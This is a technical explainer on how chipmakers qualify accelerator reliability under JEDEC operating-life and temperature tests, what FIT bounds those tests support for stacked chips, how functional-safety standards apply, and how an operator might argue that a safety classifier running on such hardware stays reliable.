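The plan's central test is called high-temperature operating life (HTOL). Under JEDEC's 2009 edition, the maker takes 77 parts from each of three production lots and runs all 231 for 1,000 hours at a junction temperature of at least 125 °C and the highest rated supply voltage. If the stress causes even one part to fail, the product doesn't pass. The *Device Reliability Report* (2022) from Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips owned by AMD, lists the same sample size, temperature and duration.

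| Test in the 2009 edition | Conditions | Parts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | Powered, at least 125 °C | 3 × 77 | 1,000 hours |
| Storage | Unpowered, 150 °C | 3 × 25 | 1,000 hours |
| Temperature cycling | −55 to 125 °C | 3 × 25 | 700 cycles |
| Milder temperature cycling (alternative) | 0 to 100 °C | 3 × 25 | 2,300 cycles |
| Humidity with voltage | 85 °C, 85% humidity | 3 × 25 | 1,000 hours |
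| Faster humidity test (alternative) | 130 °C, 85% humidity | 3 × 25 | 96 hours |

Temperature cycling cracks solder and separates layers. In the humidity test, moisture corrodes metal, and the applied voltage helps metal ions migrate between wires. Before either test, the parts go through heating that imitates soldering onto a circuit board.

Burn-in, which screens the units customers receive, is a shorter test of the same kind, according to IEC's *High temperature operating life* (2025).

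### From 231 parts to a failure rate

Suppose a share p of all parts would fail the operating-life test. The chance that 231 randomly chosen parts all pass is (1 − p)^231. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 10%:

(1 − p)^231 = 0.1, so p ≈ 1%

The tests with 75 parts can rule out only a share of failing parts above about 3%. AMD's published tests of its stacked cache were of this kind, so the same limit applies to them if AMD used the minimum sample.

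To turn the result into a failure rate, an engineer converts the test hours into hours of use. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the Arrhenius formula equates 1,000 hours at 125 °C with about 9,760 hours at 85 °C. The bound on the failure rate is then

λ ≤ 2.3/(231 × 9,760 hours) ≈ 1,020 FIT

where 2.3 is −ln 0.1. In a fleet of 16,384 accelerators, the size of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, this rate would permit one failure every 60 hours. If the chips ran at 105 °C, the bound would be about 3,400 FIT, or one failure every 18 hours.

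These figures are limits of the evidence and don't predict how often the product will fail. A product with a true failure rate of 10 FIT at 85 °C would pass the test 98% of the time, but one with a true rate of 300 FIT would also pass about half the time. If both passed, a buyer couldn't tell from that result alone which was more reliable.

Xilinx's results show how much a published FIT figure depends on the amount of testing. For 11 of its 13 manufacturing processes, from 350 nm to 7 nm, the figure is between 10 and 12 FIT. These figures are similar because Xilinx bases each one on about a million device-hours at 125 °C, and a million device-hours with no failures always gives nearly the same result. The 90 nm process has a figure of 2 FIT because Xilinx has tested it for 7.5 million device-hours.

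The failure-rate bound depends as much on the assumed temperature and confidence level. Xilinx reports 12 FIT for its 7 nm chips at 55 °C and 60% confidence. The table shows the bound recalculated from the same test data under other assumptions.

| Temperature in use | Confidence | Bound for the 7 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 60% | 12 FIT |
| 55 °C | 90% | 29 FIT |
| 85 °C | 90% | about 230 FIT |
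| 105 °C | 90% | about 780 FIT |

An accelerator buyer who took the 12 FIT at face value could therefore underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of 20 to 65.

Qualification also counts only parts that fail their electrical tests after the stress, while an interruption in training may come from a fault that disappears after a restart. Meta attributed 148 interruptions of its Llama 3 training to GPU faults other than memory faults, or about 7,000 FIT per GPU. That rate is well above 1,020 FIT, but it doesn't show that the GPUs would have failed qualification.

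JEDEC also requires makers to measure how often particle strikes flip bits, but it sets no maximum rate. Xilinx estimates 20 FIT per megabit, plus or minus 50%, for one type of memory in its 7 nm chips. At that rate, an accelerator with 256 megabytes of on-chip cache would have about 43,000 FIT of flipped bits, over forty times the 1,020 FIT bound. Makers handle these errors with error-correcting codes.

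### Where a stack strains the assumptions

The 2022 edition of JEDEC's standard notes that estimating failure rates usually takes larger samples than qualification does. It also tells makers who suspect a new failure mechanism to study how that mechanism responds to stress, rather than apply the standard conditions as they stand. Hybrid bonds, inter-layer vias and transistors made at low temperature all give reason to do such a study.

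The 1,020 FIT bound assumes that every failure has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The bound would be about 1,960 FIT at 0.5 eV and about 380 FIT at 1.0 eV. A stack contains solder, copper bonds, memory cells and transistors, whose failures don't all have the same activation energy. The drift in SkyWater's nanotube transistors didn't follow the Arrhenius formula.

The bound also assumes one temperature for the whole part. In a powered stack, the hottest layer might be at 125 °C during the test while another is at 110 °C. If both run at 85 °C in service, the test ages the cooler layer less than half as much as the hotter one. The memory may also prevent a test at 125 °C. If it limited the test of the complete accelerator to 105 °C, the bound for use at 85 °C would rise to about 3,000 FIT. The maker could test the memory and the processor separately, each at its own limit, but those tests wouldn't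 cover the joints between them.

Cost is another obstacle. Running 231 accelerators at 750 W each, the power of an MI300X, takes 173 kW for six weeks, not counting cooling. The 2009 edition of JEDEC's standard lets a maker use a third of the normal sample size for a "single unique and expensive component", which might describe a large accelerator. With 77 parts, the upper bound on the share that fail rises to about 3%, and the upper bound on the failure rate at 85 °C rises to about 3,060 FIT.

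Cracks caused by temperature swings need a different formula. For solder, JEDEC assumes that the damage from each swing grows with the square of its size, so 700 test cycles of 180 °C equal

700 × (180/40)² = 14,175 swings of 40 °C

JEDEC compares this with expected use, which it assumes to be 2,000 such swings in five years for a desktop computer but only 44 in 11 years, or four a year, for a server. An accelerator can heat up and cool down whenever a job starts or stops. If its temperature swung by 40 °C every hour, it would use up the 14,175 swings in about 1.6 years. Operators can count their own accelerators' swings from temperature logs.

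A test chamber heats the whole package fairly evenly, so two silicon chips in a stack expand together. In service, one chip may be hotter than its neighbour and expand more. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, so a 10 °C difference would pull a joint located 5 mm from the centre sideways by up to 0.13 µm each time the load rises. Engineers can reproduce this movement by switching the chip's own power on and off.

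Three production lots are a small sample of a factory's output. If a polishing fault affected one lot in 20, there would be an 86% chance that none of the three had it. Even if the test caught every faulty lot, three passing lots would show only that at most 54% of lots are faulty, at 90% confidence. The 231 parts are therefore much weaker evidence about faults that affect whole lots than about faults that occur in parts at random. Stacking makes this problem worse because a stack combines memory, logic and bonding from different lots.

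Chipmakers partly compensate for this by continuing to test. For processes up to four years old, Xilinx takes 45 parts per product family every quarter and runs them for 1,000 hours. A sample of that size has a 10% chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of parts, but repeated samples are unlikely to miss a problem that persists.

JESD47 tests are also done before parts are soldered to a board. A separate JEDEC document, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of and Failure Mechanisms* (2023), covers assembled devices. An accelerator buyer needs both kinds of evidence, because a large package puts more strain on the solder joints at its edges.

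### What makers add to the test

Chipmakers also study each kind of wear separately. The 2009 edition of JEDEC's standard requires data on electromigration, stress migration, insulator breakdown and two kinds of transistor ageing when they qualify a new manufacturing technology. They usually get the data from small test structures, which they can stress much harder than a complete chip. They don't have to repeat the work for every new product.

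Texas Instruments uses such data to calculate the lifetime of its embedded processor designs. Its paper *Design-Based Approach* (2024) compares this method with the operating-life test.

| Kind of wear | Operating-life test assesses it well? | Design software assesses it well? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of thin insulators | Yes | Yes |
| Bias temperature instability | Depends on the test patterns | Yes |
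| Damage by energetic electrons during switching | No | Yes |
| Electromigration | No | Yes |

The operating-life test is weak on electromigration because the chip normally runs well below its full clock speed during the test, as Texas Instruments' *Comparison of Design-Based Approach vs. HTOL Approach* (2024) explains. Less switching means less current in the wires. If the current density in the test is half that in service, the wires age a quarter as fast, by Black's equation with n = 2. If the service temperature is 105 °C, testing at 125 °C speeds up ageing about fourfold, assuming an activation energy of 0.9 eV. The two effects roughly cancel, so 1,000 hours of testing represents about 1,000 hours of use, or six weeks.

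This gap matters because electromigration may limit a processor's life. *AM625/623 Lifetime Reliability Analysis Results* (2024) reports that it was consistently the limiting mechanism in one Texas Instruments processor family. A stack's power wiring carries current for several layers, so electromigration is likely to matter there too. *The HTOL-Based Approach* (2024), from the same series, adds that a test with no failures gives little information about when wear-out will begin.

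*Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (Sapatnekar, 2026) describes the electromigration checks in today's design software as mainly rule-based, with known limitations. Researchers have faster and more accurate physics-based models, but these aren't yet used in practice. Texas Instruments' method also leaves out most package failures, including many of those that matter most for a stack. These failures vary with the package and with the customer's temperature swings and humidity.

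In *3D-IC Test and Reliability*, Samuel (2025) likewise argues that makers of 3D chips can't rely on standard qualification alone, and recommends combining physical models with actual operating conditions. Samuel writes for Cadence, which sells software for this purpose, but JEDEC's warnings support the argument.

### COIN-3D and open reliability tools

Most software for designing 3D chips is proprietary, which makes reliability claims hard for outsiders to check. COIN-3D, a project funded by the European Union, is developing open-source alternatives. *COIN-3D* (Gourdoumanis, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration between the University of Thessaly and universities in Amsterdam, Bremen and Glasgow.

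One of its tools, 3DPX, lays out circuits across several layers and handles both bonded stacks and monolithic chips. For electromigration, the team models how mechanical stress builds up along a wire. It also trained a faster machine-learning model on detailed simulations, which designers can use to find wires at risk before the layout is complete.

The project also links wear to workload. A processor simulator calculates the temperature and current a program causes, and a reliability model estimates the resulting damage. The simulator can then use that estimate to test whether moving a task or lowering the voltage would extend the chip's life. For a stacked accelerator, the calculated temperatures could replace the assumption of one constant temperature.

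So far, the project's electromigration results come from simulated power grids and models trained on simulations. Its predictions still need to be compared with real stacks that have aged to failure.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly or failing harmlessly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Each defines levels, called SILs in IEC 61508 and ASILs in ISO 26262, with stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm.

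The limits below come from Rajaram's Texas Instruments paper, *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates*, except for the SIL 3 limit, which comes from IEC 61508. The paper gives 10 FIT for SIL 3, but the standard allows up to 100 FIT.

| Level | Maximum rate of dangerous random failures | Minimum share of failures that are safe or covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL B | 100 FIT | 90% |
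| ISO 26262, ASIL C | 100 FIT | 97% |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 10 FIT | 99% |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 1,000 FIT | 90% |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 100 FIT | 99% |

To demonstrate 10 FIT at 85 °C with the JEDEC operating-life test, a maker would need about 23,600 parts and no failures. If each part used 750 W, the test would draw nearly 18 megawatts. Chips in field use could supply the operating hours more cheaply. Meta's 16,384 GPUs, for example, would have to run for about 1.6 years without a dangerous failure. But the operator would have to be sure of detecting every such failure, which silent data corruption makes difficult.

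The standards avoid this problem by limiting dangerous failures instead of all failures. If a chip has a failure rate of 1,020 FIT and its safety mechanisms catch 99% of failures in time, about 10 FIT remain. The designer needs evidence for the 99%, often from injecting faults into a simulation of the chip. The system must also respond safely after detecting a fault. The 10 FIT limit applies to the combined total for every component that could cause the dangerous event.

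Designers rarely get the starting failure rate from tests alone. Texas Instruments takes it from industry handbooks, whose formulas use factors such as transistor count, temperature and package type. One handbook, IEC TR 62380, dates from 2004. IEC later withdrew it, but ISO adopted its method in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The handbook's package formula includes temperature swings, but its 2004 data can't have come from modern hybrid-bonded stacks. Rajaram also notes that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 don't support calculations with a changing failure rate, so engineers use a pessimistic constant rate to represent wear-out.

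Neither standard includes systematic faults in these rates. These faults come from mistakes in design, development or manufacturing, and may affect every unit. For example, a FIT calculation for random faults would not reveal a cooling design that left one layer of every stack too hot. The standards rely on a careful development process to prevent such mistakes, with reviews, tests and a documented argument that the system is safe.

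### How the standards treat stacked chips

Part 11 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) gives guidelines for semiconductors. It has separate sections on digital chips, analogue chips, programmable chips, multi-core chips and sensors, but none on stacked chips. Designers can still apply its general methods. The most relevant is dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could disable several parts at once. In a stack, these include a fault in a shared power via, a void under several circuits and a blocked heatsink.

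More specific guidance may take time. In March 2026, ISO's revision of Part 11 was still a working draft. UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition of the standard would not be published before 2027.

Carmakers are also starting with simpler packages. Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software, wrote in December 2025 that automotive work on multi-chip packages focuses on chips placed side by side. An industry group was still considering safety extensions to UCIe, a common standard for connections between chips in a package.

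Data-centre accelerators generally go through reliability qualification, which is different from functional-safety certification. Microsoft, for example, tests its chips under harsher conditions than JEDEC requires and exposes them to neutron beams to estimate the rate of transient errors. The leading data-centre accelerators appear to have no public certificate under the functional-safety standards ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, so an operator that uses one for safety-relevant work has to build much of the safety argument itself.

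### A safety argument for one workload

Suppose an operator runs a classifier continuously on 100 stacked accelerators to screen messages to a chatbot and block requests for help with making weapons. The operator wants to show that hardware faults will cause the classifier to miss at most one such request in ten years. The target and the arithmetic are illustrative.

If an accelerator stops, the classifier produces no score. At the qualification bound of 1,020 FIT, the 100 accelerators would have at most about 0.9 such failures a year. None of them would let a message through if the software blocked every message without a score, so the software's response matters more here than the exact failure rate. The operator can test that response by switching off accelerators while the service is running.

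Silent errors are a bigger threat. If one accelerator in 1,000 has a defect that corrupts data, as Google's estimate suggests, the service would have an average of 0.1 defective accelerators. The median accelerator known to be defective at Google produced about eight wrong outputs a year. At that rate, the service would produce 0.8 wrong outputs a year, which is eight times the target if each one let a dangerous message through. Many would be harmless, but the operator can't assume so without evidence, and the worst accelerators would make far more errors than the median.

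The operator therefore also runs every message on a second accelerator and blocks it if either copy flags it. A message that should be blocked now gets through only if both copies are wrong. To meet the target, the second copy can repeat at most one in eight of the first copy's wrong outputs. Independent faults would almost never make both copies wrong on the same message, so the argument depends on how many faults the copies share.

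| Claim | Evidence needed | Do chip tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The design and process have no major weakness | Qualification on several lots | Yes |
| Each accelerator worked when it shipped | Factory tests of logic, memory and joints | Yes, for the faults they cover |
| Permanent failures stay below a stated rate | Operating-life tests, with temperature and confidence level | Yes, if the assumptions hold |
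| Wear-out begins after the planned replacement date | Ageing data and design analysis | Partly |
| Every layer stays within its temperature limit | Sensors in each layer, coolant measurements, tests with a cooler switched off | No |
| Voltage and clock speed stay within limits | Signed firmware, tests after every update | No |
| The service notices wrong results | Fault injection, comparison of the two copies | No |
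| The two copies rarely fail together | Separate packages, power and cooling; analysis of shared causes | No |
| Faulty units leave service promptly | Alarm records, repair times, tests of replacements | No |

To reduce shared faults, the operator can put the two copies in separate racks with separate coolant pumps, and use accelerators from different production lots. It can also update the firmware on one set first and wait before updating the other. Using accelerators from two makers would protect against many design errors, though the service would have to compare decisions instead of exact scores. A corrupted input would still affect both copies.

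Monitoring can also test the argument's assumptions. With 200 accelerators and the rates above, the operator would expect hardware faults to make the copies disagree about 1.6 times a year. A disagreement every week would mean the assumed defect rate was much too low or something else was wrong. If the copies never disagreed, the operator should inject an error to check that the comparison works.

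The argument also needs updating when the hardware or workload changes. JEDEC calls for makers to requalify a product after changes such as those to bonding, vias or chip thickness, so replacement accelerators may not match the ones the operator first assessed. A new version of the classifier could make the chip draw more current and expose slow paths that the old version didn't.

### Why reliability tests don't rule out tampering

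All these calculations assume that faults occur by chance. Someone who tampers with a chip can choose a change that the tests won't find. For example, a hidden circuit could stay inactive until it received one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. The modified chips could still pass the operating-life, temperature-cycling and humidity tests.

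A passing sample doesn't give a useful bound against tampering, because an attacker could modify only the accelerators going to one customer, and the maker would never include those among its 231 test parts. Running each message on two accelerators wouldn't help if both had the same modification. Stacking gives an attacker more places to interfere, because the chips may come from several suppliers and the inner ones are difficult to inspect after bonding.

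Protection against tampering needs separate evidence, such as records of who handled each chip, checks of the design files, signed firmware and physical inspection of some finished units. The car industry also has separate standards for the two problems. Synopsys lists ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for the cybersecurity of road vehicles.
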